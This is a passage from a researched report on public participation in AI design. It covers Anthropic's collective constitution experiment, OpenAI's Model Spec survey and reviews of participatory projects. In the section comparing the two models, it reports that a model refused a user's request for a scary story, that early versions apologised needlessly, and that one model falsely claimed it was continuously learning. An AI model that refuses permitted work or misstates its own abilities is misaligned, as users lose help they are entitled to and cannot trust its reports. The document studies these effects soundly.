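Amsterdam never tested Smart Check with and without the changes its advisers prompted, so it is unclear how much difference their advice made. In 2023 the AI company Anthropic came much closer to a controlled test by training two versions of a chatbot that differed only in their written principles. Anthropic's staff compiled one set, and about 1,000 Americans proposed and voted on the other.

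The version trained on the public's principles gave less stereotyped answers on a standard test, but human raters seem to have found it slightly more harmful. Public input can therefore change how a model behaves. The researchers tested the models only on set questions and with paid raters, so it is unknown whether public input made the chatbot less harmful to real users.

### How a list of principles trains a chatbot

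A chatbot starts as a language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train it further to give the kinds of answers they want. Anthropic does part of this training with a method called Constitutional AI, which relies on a set of written principles called a constitution.

At the time of the experiment, the method worked roughly as follows. The chatbot wrote two responses to a prompt, such as a request for help with revenge on a neighbour. A second model, the grader, picked the response that better fitted a principle, such as "Choose the response that is least threatening or aggressive". Many such choices trained another model to score responses, and the chatbot then learned to write responses that scored highly.

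The chatbot still learned which answers were helpful from paid workers' judgements, and the developers, not the public, decided how to weigh helpfulness against harmlessness. This weighting affected the chatbot more than the developers expected. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, the company's first account of the experiment, describes early versions that answered "hey" by apologising for their harmful previous responses. The team fixed this by giving the harmlessness data less weight.

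### What the public proposed

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that develops ways for the public to influence AI, collected the principles. They recruited 1,002 adults who roughly matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. They could not balance the sample by race because the survey company's tools did not track it.

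Participants also had to have read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family in the previous few months. In pilot studies without this filter, people often submitted confused or irrelevant text. The filter made the data cleaner but excluded people who take no interest in chatbots and may still be affected by them.

The participants used Polis, an online platform on which people vote on one another's short statements. They could agree, disagree or pass, and had to vote on about 30 statements before adding their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start the process, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each. (The paper gives an average of 34 votes per person, but that is the average per statement.)

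CIP removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and proposals it considered irrelevant or impossible to carry out, leaving 275 statements. One participant wanted the AI to report illegal activity, and another wanted to bar people with criminal records from using it. The organisers rejected both proposals because training on a constitution could not implement them. The public could therefore influence how the chatbot talked, but not who could use it or whether Anthropic should build it.

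### Agreement across opinion groups

The organisers could have kept whatever most participants supported, but then a large group could have outvoted a smaller one every time. They instead used a measure called group-aware consensus (GAC). The software sorted participants into groups who voted alike, and found two. For each statement *s*, it estimated the probability that a random member of each group *g* would agree, and multiplied these probabilities together:

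GAC(*s*) = ∏ P(agree | *g*, *s*)

With two groups, a statement's score is the share of the first group that agrees with it multiplied by the share of the second that agrees. The score is 1 if everyone in both groups agrees, and 0 if nobody in one of the groups does. The organisers included statements that scored at least 0.723.

The table shows two invented statements, assuming that 80% of participants belong to group A and 20% to group B.

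| | Agreement in group A | Agreement in group B | Agreement overall | GAC | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First statement | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74 | Included |
| Second statement | 95% | 40% | 84% | 0.95 × 0.40 = 0.38 | Excluded |

These statements would get almost the same result in a simple vote, but under GAC the second fails by a wide margin because most of the smaller group does not support it.

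The organisers chose the threshold of 0.723 because it produced 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution, and they thought training was more likely to work if the two documents were similar in size. The median statement scored 0.70, just short of the threshold. After merging similar statements and rewording them as instructions, the organisers had 75 principles, compared with Anthropic's 58. About half of the concepts in the two documents overlapped.

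Unlike the Borda count in Pittsburgh, GAC scores each statement separately, so participants never had to rank honesty against kindness. The organisers left the model to resolve conflicts between such principles. They also didn't show participants examples of how a chatbot might apply a principle.

This probably made agreement easier. Huang and colleagues found little polarisation in the votes and suggest that public participation could "transcend partisan divides". But the principles that passed include "Choose the response that has the most good qualities" and "Choose the response that is most acceptable". People who agree with these may still disagree about what a chatbot should say about abortion. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that agreement on a principle can hide disagreement about how to apply it.

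### Did the rule exclude minority claims?

The paper's appendix gives examples of statements that failed. Too few people overall agreed that AI "should not give advice", should have emotion, should be an ordained minister, or should not be trained with the principles of diversity, equity and inclusion. Two others, one putting the common good above individual rights and one putting individual liberty above collective welfare, failed because the opinion groups disagreed. Both appear in the appendix as "public statements", but they are word-for-word copies of statements the researchers had supplied.

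The researchers also supplied statements that the AI should prioritise the needs of marginalised communities, respect non-Western perspectives and address historical injustices. These seem to have failed too. None of the 75 principles mentions any of these aims, though one is about accepting people of different races, religions and economic backgrounds.

Statements that matter mostly to a minority can fail. If the two opinion groups support a statement equally, about 85% of each must agree for it to succeed, since 0.85 × 0.85 is about 0.723. Suppose 10% of each group has a disability and all of them support a statement about disability. If 70% of the other participants agree and the rest pass because they have never thought about the issue, total agreement is 73% and the score is 0.53. A pass lowers the score as much as a disagreement does. About 83% of the people without disabilities would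 have to agree for the statement to succeed.

GAC protects groups that vote differently from everyone else, and these may not be the groups most at risk of harm. Disabled people or recent immigrants might be spread across both opinion groups, where their votes would count no more than in an ordinary poll. Even a minority that forms its own opinion group can only block principles, because getting one adopted takes broad support from the others.

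Some minority claims do have that support. For example, the principle that responses should be "accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities" passed. Anthropic's own constitution had nothing so specific, so the process did reveal a gap that the company's staff had left.

But Anthropic's staff had also included principles that the public left out, such as four against offending people from non-Western backgrounds or from poorer and less industrialised countries. Everyone in the sample lived in the United States, so most of the people those principles protect had no vote. Huang and colleagues acknowledge this limit and recommend testing the method in other countries. They also chose not to analyse the votes by demographic group, partly for privacy, so the paper doesn't show whether the excluded statements had more support among the people they were meant to help.

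### How the two models compared

Anthropic trained two models, "Public" and "Standard", one on each constitution. Both had the same training text, human feedback, prompts, settings and random seeds, so Huang and colleagues could attribute differences between them to the principles. They included Claude Instant 1.2, a commercial model of the same size, to check that the training had worked. All three models are now several generations old, so their scores are useful only for comparing them with each other.

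| Measure | Public model | Standard model | Claude Instant 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language understanding (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 | 73.2 |
| School mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 | 86.4 |
| Helpfulness (Elo score) | 6 | 8 | 0 |
| Harmlessness (Elo score) | 0 | 22 | 0 |

The Public model was about as capable as the Standard model and scored lower for bias on all nine dimensions tested: age, disability, gender identity, nationality, physical appearance, race, religion, sexual orientation and socioeconomic status. In its first account, Anthropic called the difference in bias "clear but small".

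The harmlessness result is confusing because the paper labels it in three ways. The text first calls it harmlessness, then says it implies that people found the Standard model "slightly more helpful". The table calls it "harmfulness", which would make the Public model the safer one. Harmlessness is probably the correct label, because the researchers say they asked raters about helpfulness and harmlessness, and they interpret the higher score as favouring the Standard model. If the Public model had been significantly less harmful, they would surely have listed this among its benefits.

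The difference is small. A lead of 22 Elo points means that raters would prefer the Standard model about 53% of the time. Huang and colleagues describe this lead as only just statistically significant, and they treat the models as equivalent in their abstract. Anthropic had earlier reported no significant difference. CIP called the experiment a success, saying that the Public model was less biased and performed equally well in the other tests, including helpfulness and harmlessness. That agrees with Anthropic's earlier report, but the scores in the 2024 paper suggest that the Public model may have been slightly less harmless.

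The two models also behaved differently in conversation. When the researchers asked whether the moon landing was faked, the Public model explained that it was not, while the Standard model declined to take a view. The public's principles emphasized facts and objectivity more, and in this case they produced a better answer.

Other public principles had side effects. One was to choose the response that is "least scary", and the Public model then refused a user's request for a scary story. Another favoured responses that indicate "learning from mistakes and improvement". When asked whether it could learn new things, the Public model replied that it was continuously learning and getting smarter, while the Standard model correctly said that it did not learn from new information. The public had also approved several principles about telling the truth, but they didn't prevent this mistake. The researchers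 picked these prompts to bring out differences between the models, so the examples don't show how often such failures would occur.

The Public model's answers to opinion polls were also two to three percentage points less similar to Americans' own answers, whatever their politics, even though Americans wrote the rules it was trained on. This is probably because the model more often declined to give an opinion. People with strong political opinions may still reasonably want a chatbot to keep quiet about politics.

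### Was public involvement the cause?

The experiment isolates the effect of replacing one list of principles with another, so it is better evidence about the effect of involvement than any of the earlier cases. But the lists differed in more than who wrote them. More than half of the public's principles encouraged good behaviour, while Anthropic's focused more on avoiding bad behaviour. Anthropic's list also repeated some ideas, whereas the organisers had removed most repetition from the public's list.

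A company could change the style of its principles, or add one about disability, without consulting anyone. To find out what the public contributed, Anthropic could have trained a third model on a list that experts had rewritten in the same style and with the same aim of reducing bias. It could also have trained several models on each list with different random seeds, to see how much the scores varied by chance.

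Using the same prompts for both models made the comparison cleaner but may have weakened the public's influence. A principle about disability has little effect if few of the training prompts involve disability. Anthropic later said that sharing the prompts was "likely a mistake", because some of the public's principles may not have been relevant to them. Prompts chosen to suit the public's principles might have given the public a larger effect, good or bad.

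### What a bias benchmark can show

The bias scores come from the Bias Benchmark for QA, a test made up of questions that the given information can't answer. Suppose a wheelchair user and a cyclist both applied for a job, and the question is which of them was unqualified. The right answer is that there is no way to know. A model that tends to name the wheelchair user is relying on a stereotype.

In simplified form, the score is the share of stereotyped answers minus the share of answers that go against the stereotype. If a model names the wheelchair user in 20 of 100 such questions and the cyclist in 10, its score is 10%. If it then says "I don't know" more often, so that these numbers fall to 10 and 5, its score halves to 5%, even though it still picks the stereotyped answer in two-thirds of its guesses.

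The Public model may have improved partly in this way, since it also declined to answer more of the opinion questions. That would still be an improvement, because a model shouldn't guess who is unqualified. But the model would have become more cautious without necessarily losing its stereotypes.

Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle about accessibility may explain why the disability score improved more than most. This is plausible, but Anthropic also reports an especially large improvement in the score for physical appearance, which no public principle mentions. A general change, such as greater caution, could explain both improvements.

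Even a model with a perfect score could harm people in ways the test doesn't cover. A recruiter is more likely to ask a chatbot to summarise ten applications than to ask which of two strangers is unqualified. If the summary describes a career gap as a weakness when the cause was illness, the applicant may lose the job without learning why. Measuring this kind of harm would require giving each model to randomly chosen recruiters and comparing how disabled applicants fared. Huang and colleagues also call for more realistic tests of how the models affect their users.

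### What reached Anthropic's later models

Anthropic used very little of the public constitution in its products. *The Claude 3 Model Family*, which describes models announced in March 2024, says that most of their principles were the same as those published in May 2023. The company added one principle from the public exercise, which told the model to be understanding of and accessible to people with disabilities. Anthropic says this addition reduced stereotype bias. Claude 3 differed from earlier models in many other ways, so checking this claim would require training the same model without the principle.

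Anthropic could ignore the other 74 principles, so for its products the exercise was only a consultation. But many of the 74 covered things already in Anthropic's constitution, so counting only the one principle it added understates how closely its rules matched what people wanted.

In January 2026 Anthropic replaced the list with a long document that explains how it wants its models to behave and why. According to Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, the company asked outside experts and earlier Claude models for feedback, and it expects to consult experts in fields such as law, philosophy, theology and psychology on future versions. The acknowledgements in Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's Constitution* name 17 outside commenters but do not mention a public survey or vote. Willison (2026) noticed that the commenters included two Catholic clergymen.

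The new format would be harder to put to a vote. Participants in 2023 could judge a one-sentence statement in a few seconds, but the new document is more than 35,000 tokens (words or parts of words) long, according to Willison. Anthropic moved away from separate principles because it thinks models need to understand the reasons for rules to apply them well in new situations. The change may make the models safer, but it also gives more influence to people with the time and training to comment on a long philosophical document.

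Outsiders can still comment after a company publishes its chatbot's rules. Anthropic invited criticism, and in *Claude’s AI Constitution Series*, Wimmer, Ferentinos and colleagues recommended that it use human rights law as the basis for the ethical terms it had left undefined. The company does not have to act on such advice.

In December 2025, Anthropic also used an AI interviewer to ask nearly 81,000 Claude users, in 159 countries and 70 languages, what they think. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* quotes one user who had been laid off by a company that wanted to replace them with AI. According to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* research page, the company uses findings from its research to change Claude's behaviour. The interviews reached far more people and places than the 2023 exercise, but only people who already used Claude.

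### OpenAI's survey on its Model Spec

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has a similar document called the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how the company compared the document with the preferences of about 1,000 people in 19 countries. About a third of them lived in the United States, and all could read English.

OpenAI showed people prompts on sensitive subjects instead of asking them to vote on principles. Each participant reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible responses to each, and explained the ranking. This avoids some of the vagueness of the Anthropic exercise, because people had to choose between specific answers.

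OpenAI then had an AI model rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. People agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If this figure is based on pairs of responses, random guessing would score 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the model may have agreed with participants partly because it had learned from earlier data about human preferences, rather than because of the Model Spec.

Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers and an AI system turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which went to OpenAI's internal reviewers. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), the company accepted a change about political content for a broad audience but not one about political content tailored to particular people, and it deferred a change about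 erotica.

OpenAI had a reasonable argument for rejecting some of what people wanted. A participant judging a single persuasive political message may find it harmless, and can't easily see that a system writing a different message for each of a million voters could manipulate an election. Participants also did not have to weigh a preference for erotica against children's safety.

This is a limit of the method, not necessarily of the public, since OpenAI could have explained these risks to participants and asked them again. It did not check its final proposals with them either, so nobody knows whether they would have recognised the changes as their own. The exercise measured how well the Model Spec matched people's preferences. A closer match would make the rules more popular, and perhaps more legitimate, but would not necessarily make the chatbot less harmful.

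### Who counts as the public?

These exercises recruited different people, all described as the public. In *Who is the public?*, written after a workshop she ran at the University of California, Berkeley, Dai (2026) argues that the choice of whom to recruit affects which concerns come up and how to interpret them. She wants AI evaluations to draw on the experiences of people outside the industry, and discusses three groups that could supply them.

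Users are one source of input. Their conversations and posts show how they use a chatbot, but often not why they used it or what happened afterwards. Users may also be unusually positive about AI. Dai describes poll results, presented at the workshop, showing that AI experts and Claude users were generally positive about AI, while a representative sample of Americans was generally negative. If that is right, Anthropic's interviews with its own users probably understate how worried other people are.

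Other participants are recruited for a study or poll, as in the Public constitution and OpenAI's survey. Researchers can ask them more precise questions and balance the sample by age or income. But Dai notes that academic studies typically pay up to $10 an hour, less than the minimum wage in 30 US states, and that it is unclear how this affects who takes part. A balanced sample will also contain very few members of any small group. If one person in 200 has suffered a particular harm from a chatbot, a sample of 1,000 will include about five such people, and their votes will hardly affect the result.

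The last group is anyone who wants to report a problem. Including them would let people harmed by a chatbot come forward without waiting for a researcher to choose them. As with the Boston protesters, those who do may not be typical, so their reports would be a poor guide to how common a problem is. They could still reveal problems that a representative sample would miss. But people can report only the harms they know about, and a job applicant rejected because of a chatbot's summary may not know that the employer used a chatbot.

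## Reviews of many participatory projects, and the charge that most participation is symbolic

The exercises at Anthropic and OpenAI, like the five cases before them, are unusually well documented. Reviews of many projects give a better idea of what is typical. They find that most participatory AI projects consult people about details and let them decide very little. None of these reviews counts how many projects measured harm after launch, so they can't show whether involvement usually reduces it.

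The reviews support critics who call most participation symbolic. But if few projects give people real influence, there is little evidence of what real influence would achieve. The closest large body of evidence comes from ordinary office software, where involving users seems to help somewhat, improving their attitudes more than their performance.

### What participants could decide in 80 projects

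Delgado and colleagues reviewed 80 research papers that described using participatory methods to design AI systems. They searched the proceedings of computing and AI conferences for terms such as "participatory design" and "co-design", then widened the search to terms such as "deliberation". They excluded papers that only argued for or against participation. Two researchers coded each paper for why the project involved people, what those people could influence, who they were and how they took part.

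| What the project did | Projects (of 80) |
|---|---|
| Let stakeholders shape the user interface | 80 |
| Described meeting the same participants more than once | 18 |
| Involved stakeholders in order to shape the system's scope and purpose | 8 |
| Let stakeholders influence the model, its goal or its thresholds | 8 |
| Kept community stakeholders involved throughout | 3 |
| Let stakeholders rule out AI | 0 |

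Thresholds and goals largely determine whom a system wrongly flags, but only one project in ten gave participants any input on the model. Interface choices can matter too. At Duke, the way warnings reached doctors may have mattered more than the model. But a clearer screen for the caseworker does little to help a parent whom a model scores for risk.

Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the 80 projects, often by approaching whoever was easy to reach. One researcher told Delgado and colleagues that "participatory" often meant two hours of someone's time, and argued that this was still better than nothing. Delgado and colleagues think that is not always true, because a token exercise can take the place of a more serious one.

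The zero in the last row is weaker evidence against participation than it seems. If participants had persuaded a team to drop AI, the team would probably not have published a paper about designing an AI system, so the search would have missed it. We therefore can't tell from the review how often participants stop a project at the start.

Mushkani's map of 131 projects is much more encouraging. It classes 39 as led by communities, 26 as co-design and only six as public consultation, so the first two groups make up about half the total. The main reason for the difference is probably that projects needed documented influence to be included, which excluded those that merely tested a product on users. The map therefore shows that substantial involvement exists in many places, but Delgado and colleagues' review is a better guide to how common it is among research projects that call themselves participatory.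 *The Right to AI* (2025), a smaller comparison of nine projects, also found that many shared knowledge with participants more than they shared power.

Neither large review examines harm. Delgado and colleagues coded the form of participation but not its results. Mushkani recorded who took part, at what stage and with what influence, but not what happened to the people affected.

### Hospitals and companies

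A review of clinical tools comes closer to reporting outcomes. Rambach, Gleim and colleagues (2026) screened 4,318 records for *Participatory Design of AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* and found 37 studies that had involved clinical staff. Many studies reported that staff had identified practical requirements and made the tools easier to use and understand. In six, staff helped identify which variables the model should learn from. Developers still made most of the decisions about the model itself.

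Most of the studies included no explicit discussion of fairness or bias with the staff. Staff can't warn designers about an unfair error if nobody raises the subject or shows them the figures. Doctors took part in nearly every study and nurses in fewer, although nurses provide most direct care and may notice changes in a patient that are never recorded. The review focused on involving staff, so it provides little evidence about involving patients.

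Many of the 37 studies tested prototypes, small samples or simulated cases. A simulation can test whether a doctor understands a warning, but not whether the warning reduces patient deaths. Rambach and colleagues do not report how many of the tools reached routine use and then reduced harm to patients.

Companies reveal less about their methods than hospitals do. For *Going public* (2023), Groves, Peppin and colleagues interviewed nine practitioners at commercial AI labs and three outside experts. Interviewees most often mentioned consulting people outside the company, usually specialists rather than members of the public. Groves and colleagues concluded that the companies' efforts were piecemeal, gave participants no decision-making power and had little lasting effect on the labs.

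The practitioners mostly wanted to do more, but they said participation was expensive, nobody was clearly responsible for it, and those who took it on got little reward. One remembered being told to "go back and get a different answer" from participants. This is a direct form of participation-washing, since the company had apparently decided which answer it would accept. Several also found it hard to consult people about general-purpose models, because nobody could say where the models would be used.

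The sample is small, and the researchers chose interviewees partly for their existing interest in participation, so practice elsewhere in the industry may have been weaker still. But companies may have had projects that the interviewees didn't know about or couldn't discuss. The interviews also ended in January 2023, before Anthropic's and OpenAI's exercises with the public.

### What happens when the researchers leave

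For *RelAItionship Building*, Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025) interviewed five researchers and reviewed how 37 AI projects recruited participants. Most projects recruited either the people who would use the system or those who would label its data. The projects' researchers usually started the process, often through an organisation that already worked with the community.

Three of the five interviewees said that algorithms they had built for nonprofits were no longer in use. Sometimes the researchers had moved to other universities, and sometimes the nonprofit had changed how it collected data, which made the algorithm obsolete. One interviewee said there was little funding for maintaining systems. Another described a partnership that collapsed just before launch, even though the nonprofit's chief executive had been enthusiastic at first.

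The experiences of five people whom the authors already knew can't establish a general rate of abandonment. But they suggest that long-term measurements of harm are so rare partly because a system may disappear before anyone can make them. They also show that success is hard to define, since one nonprofit decided not to use the researchers' algorithm day to day but still benefited from other parts of their work. Kim and colleagues reasonably argue that evaluations should count such benefits, though these are different from making an AI system less harmful.

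### Evidence from ordinary software

Researchers have studied user participation in ordinary business software for much longer than in AI. Reviews by Olson and Ives in 1981 and by Cavaye in 1995 each found that only about a third of studies showed a positive link between participation and a system's success.

Later reviews pooled the studies' results instead of counting how many were positive, and found more consistent benefits. *The effect of user engagement on system success* (Hwang and Thorn, 1999) combined 25 studies. It found that user participation had a moderate positive correlation with system quality, system use and user satisfaction, but a minimal correlation with the system's impact on individual users.

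The meta-analysis of 82 studies by Jun He and King found the same imbalance between attitudes and productivity. They suggest that the effect on attitudes may largely reflect how heavily academics and consultants had promoted participation. They also conclude that an organisation should help people feel personally involved if it wants them to accept a system, but should use participation to give developers knowledge they lack if it wants better performance.

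This distinction matters for AI, because a workshop that teaches the designers about unreliable records may prevent mistakes even if everyone leaves annoyed.

Research on workplaces gives a sense of how large the effects on attitudes can be. Weber, Unterrainer and Höge (2019) pooled 60 field studies of employee participation in democratic enterprises. They estimated the correlation between how much say employees felt they had in decisions and several psychological outcomes:

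| Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Supportive climate, as employees perceived it | 0.44 |
| Job involvement and motivation | 0.36 |
| Job satisfaction | 0.25 |
| Helpful behaviour at work | 0.24 |

A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. If both measures follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.25 means that an employee in the top half for perceived say has about a 58% chance of being in the top half for job satisfaction, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. This difference is modest, and it may overstate the effect of participation, because satisfied employees may be more likely to believe that their managers listen to them. These figures describe whole firms, not software projects, and do not measure performance.

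Most of the software evidence is also correlational. *Understanding the Influence of User Participation and Involvement on System Success* (Abelein and Paech, 2013) reviews 58 papers, and most of the statistical studies among them found that user involvement correlated positively with success. But this correlation can arise because well-run projects have time to involve users and would have succeeded anyway.

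This research also defines success narrowly. Abelein and Paech define it as a project and its system achieving their objectives, with categories that include satisfaction, ease of use, use, quality, and finishing on time and within budget. A system that efficiently cut off benefits to eligible people could do well in every category.

### Why an office user is different from a person the system judges

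A payroll clerk helping to design payroll software is in a strong position. She uses the program every week, so she knows what goes wrong. Her employer wants her to work quickly and accurately, so it has a reason to act on her complaints. If the program is bad enough, she can go back to a spreadsheet.

A person applying for welfare has few of these advantages. He may encounter the system once, without knowing it exists, and never learn why it flagged him. He can't work around it, and his satisfaction is a poor measure of its quality, because a correct refusal may upset him as much as a mistaken one.

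The office evidence therefore applies best to staff such as Duke's nurses and Allegheny's call screeners, and only partly to affected people. Affected people also know things that developers don't, perhaps more than office workers do, because their lives are further from the developers' own. Involving them could be more useful for that reason. But an agency has less incentive to use what they say, especially if fixing the problem costs money or means catching fewer fraudsters. The effect of involving them could be larger or smaller than the average for office software, and we can't tell which from the meta-analyses.

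### The charge that participation is unpaid work or a cover

Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They use "participation as work" for the labour that AI systems already depend on, which people often do without consent or pay. People label photographs, correct a chatbot's errors or identify traffic lights to prove they are human, and companies use the results to improve their models. On this view, a company can truthfully claim that millions of people participated in its system even though none of them had a say in what it does.

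Participation as consultation is short and occasional. The experts running it may not know whom to invite, or may ignore what they hear. Sloane and colleagues point to city planning, where some authorities require workshops before approving a project, and these can become a performance. Participation as justice means a long-term partnership from which both sides benefit. Sloane and colleagues doubt that companies can manage this, because a company makes money by selling the same product in many places, and a partnership in one place doesn't carry over to the next.

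Most of this criticism concerns weak involvement, and the proposed remedies would strengthen it. Sloane and colleagues want developers to ask for consent, pay people for their work, design each consultation for its setting, and keep partnerships going. They also propose a searchable database of failures in participatory design, which would help correct the bias towards projects that went well.

The point about scale is harder to answer by improving the process, because the benefits of involvement may fade as a product spreads, even when the original involvement was excellent. Suppose a company spends a year designing a hospital alert with nurses in one city, then sells it to 300 hospitals. The nurses' knowledge of sepsis may be useful everywhere, but their choice of four alerts an hour may not suit a hospital with half the staff. The company can repeat the process at every site, which is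 expensive, or let each hospital adjust the settings, which works only if someone there has the time.

Another worry is co-optation, where powerful organisations take over the results of genuine participation. *Power to the People?* describes a network of more than 400 volunteers that built translation tools for African languages. Few projects have given participants more control than this one, whose volunteers chose their own roles and voted on meeting agendas. Yet companies with more computing power could use its open data to build profitable products that do little for speakers of those languages.

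Māori speakers in New Zealand faced the same danger of co-optation when they recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language in ten days in 2018. They responded by refusing to share the recordings with outside companies and setting their own rules for how the recordings could be used. Participation therefore need not fail because of co-optation, but influence over the design is not enough if someone else controls what happens to the result. The power to refuse can protect people after a project ends.

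Birhane and colleagues also warn that the benefits of participation can be gradual and hard to measure, and suggest that the measures may be at fault. That is reasonable for gains such as confidence or new skills. It is a weaker defence of the claim that participation reduces harm, because evaluators can count wrongful investigations, missed cases and lost benefits, and those counts should fall if the claim is true.

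### Himmelreich's case against democratizing AI

The philosopher Johannes Himmelreich makes a more fundamental argument in *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023). He opposes the call for more people to take part in more decisions about AI, even when participation is sincere. He argues, among other things, that many of these decisions don't need the kind of legitimacy that public participation is supposed to provide, and that participation duplicates existing institutions, uses resources in ways that lead to injustice, and creates its own moral blind spots. He would rather make ordinary government institutions more democratic.

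Even if the objection about legitimacy is right, participation could still reduce harm. A hospital may have no duty to let nurses vote on an alert threshold, but it may still set a better one after asking them. The objection is also weaker when a system supports coercion, as in welfare investigations, because the state owes people a justification. Birhane and colleagues partly agree with Himmelreich. They argue that decisions about coercive law need the authority of democratic institutions, and that a participatory exercise run by a company can't replace that authority.

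The record of existing institutions is mixed. In the transplant case, a law against age discrimination helped end one plan, and a lawsuit quickly changed boundaries that years of meetings had left unchanged. Both examples support Himmelreich's argument. But Amsterdam's elected councillors learned of the welfare pilot very late, and the advisers who had objected to it were part of an existing institution. Courts and councils have the authority to stop a system, but someone has to tell them what is wrong with it. Affected people can help with that, so participation and ordinary government may work better together than either does alone.

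Cost is a serious objection to participation. Duke's sepsis system, for example, took thousands of staff hours. If participation is unpaid, people with spare time will have more influence than people with two jobs. Paying participants and covering childcare reduces this unfairness but adds to the cost.

This evidence does not show that involvement fails to reduce harm, but it raises the question of whether spending the money another way would reduce harm more. Data analysis, not consultation, revealed the bias in the health-cost algorithm and in Amsterdam's first model, so an agency with a small budget might reasonably pay for a good test before it pays for a series of workshops. None of the reviews compares testing with consultation. The best choice may often be to combine them by showing participants the test results and asking what they think.

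Of the objections, the one about blind spots applies most clearly to strong involvement. Participants in the public argument over kidneys seem to have missed the race adjustment, but the experts involved don't seem to have raised it either. The example shows that participation can fail to reveal a harm, but not that experts working alone would have found it.

### Can rules prevent symbolic participation?

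If organisations told to involve people usually hold a two-hour workshop, then a law requiring involvement may mostly produce two-hour workshops, however well the best projects do. A defender of involvement can answer most of these critics by saying that agencies should do it properly, but officials considering such a law need to know how an ordinary agency with a deadline would respond to it.

One response is to make participants' influence easier to check. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) proposes a "participation ledger", based on a comparison of four urban AI projects. Each project would provide evidence of how it recruited and paid people, what roles they had, what they consented to, and which changes resulted from their contributions. A general description of how feedback entered the design earns only partial credit, because an auditor couldn't trace a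 particular contribution to a change.

A record like this would have helped in Allegheny County, where nobody can now tell what the public meetings changed. It would make participation-washing riskier, because an agency would find it hard to explain a record that listed no changes. But a long list of changes wouldn't prove that they reduced harm, and an agency could fill the list with small changes to colours and wording. The record would need to include the requests that the agency rejected and its reasons.

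Regulation could also give companies a reason to involve stakeholders. Two interviewees in the study by Groves and colleagues suggested learning from American medical device approval, which they said requires patient involvement. Another expected companies to look for ways around any new rules.

### Representatives and ombudsmen

Agencies could also have someone speak for affected people, instead of asking hundreds of them to learn about error rates. This might be a trained representative on the design team or an ombudsman (an independent official who investigates complaints). Either would cost less than repeatedly consulting a large group, and would have time to understand the system.

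Designers already use substitutes for stakeholders, but usually poor ones. Delgado and colleagues found projects in which teachers stood in for children, actors for patients, and employees of a technology company for people from backgrounds like their own. The designers chose these substitutes for convenience, and the people being represented had no way to correct or replace them. This is risky because substitutes can be wrong even when they try to be accurate. In welfare surveys by Dong and colleagues, people who didn't claim benefits misjudged what claimants wanted, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses.

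A trained representative could do better if affected people chose the representative, heard from them regularly and could remove them. Norwegian metalworkers had something like this through their union. Training also carries a risk, because a representative who spends years in meetings with an agency may come to see problems as the agency does. Fixed terms would limit this, but they would also force out experienced people.

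An ombudsman with access to the case files could compare hundreds of them and find bias that individual workshop participants would miss. A single applicant can't tell whether a mistaken investigation was bad luck or part of a pattern. The ombudsman would also need the right to examine cases in which nobody had objected, because people can't complain about a flag they never learn of.

Neither role solves the problem of power. Amsterdam's Participation Council gave clear advice, but the city was free to ignore it. An ombudsman who can only publish a report may be ignored too. One who could suspend a system until the agency answered the complaint would have real influence, but would sometimes suspend a system that was helping people, and those people would also need someone to represent them.

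## How harms move to other people, places or measures

An ombudsman who suspends a flawed system protects the people it wrongly flags but may hurt the people it was helping. A change that participants ask for can also protect some people and hurt others. An evaluator who finds that harm to one group has fallen should then check whether someone else now bears it.

### A test for displacement

Suppose a welfare office's model wrongly flags 40 applicants from group A and 20 from group B for investigation, and the office then redesigns it with advice from group A. If the new model wrongly flags 30 people from each group, the redesign has moved ten mistaken investigations from group A to group B. If it wrongly flags 20 from each, the redesign has reduced harm, because group A has 20 fewer mistaken investigations and group B has the same number as before.

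The gap between the groups is zero in both cases, so an evaluator who looked only at the gap could not tell the cases apart. The new model could also move some errors and remove others. If it wrongly flags 25 from each group, group A has 15 fewer errors and group B has five more, so five errors have moved and ten have disappeared.

Moving harm can still be an improvement if the original distribution was unjust. The old model may have flagged group A more often because past investigators had checked that group's applications more closely for mistakes. If so, group B had an unfair advantage and can't fairly complain about losing it. Any kidney patients who lost priority when OPTN corrected Black candidates' waiting times were in a similar position. But the reason for such a change is fairness, and an office that gives this reason shouldn't also claim to have reduced the total harm.

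Equalizing the number of errors across groups can be unfair, because it can move harm onto the group that was already worse off. Suppose the old model wrongly flagged 40 of the 800 people in group A (5%) and 20 of the 200 people in group B (10%). Changing the errors to 30 in each group would lower group A's rate to 3.75% and raise group B's to 15%.

The test also assumes that every error does about the same damage. A week's delay in a payment is much less serious than an eviction, so an evaluator may have to weigh one against the other. Affected people have a good claim to help set those weights.

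### Five routes

The simplest case of harm moving from one person to another is when supply is fixed. If 150 patients need a clinic's 100 appointments, 50 will go without under any ranking rule, and patients who help write the rule can change only which 50. This holds only if the clinic fills every appointment. If ten go unused each week because they are at times when nobody can come, patients who point this out can help ten people without taking an appointment from anyone else.

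Harm can also move to people who are absent from the process when a change hurts them and nobody present knows this or has a reason to mention it. Participants don't have to be selfish for this to happen. In *Secondary Stakeholders in AI*, Ajmani, Abdelkadir and Chancellor (2025) argue that calls for participation often focus on people with a direct connection to a system, such as its users. They call people with an indirect connection, such as activists and the workers who label data, secondary stakeholders. A child welfare project may invite social workers, parents and officials without anyone thinking of the people who prepared its data.

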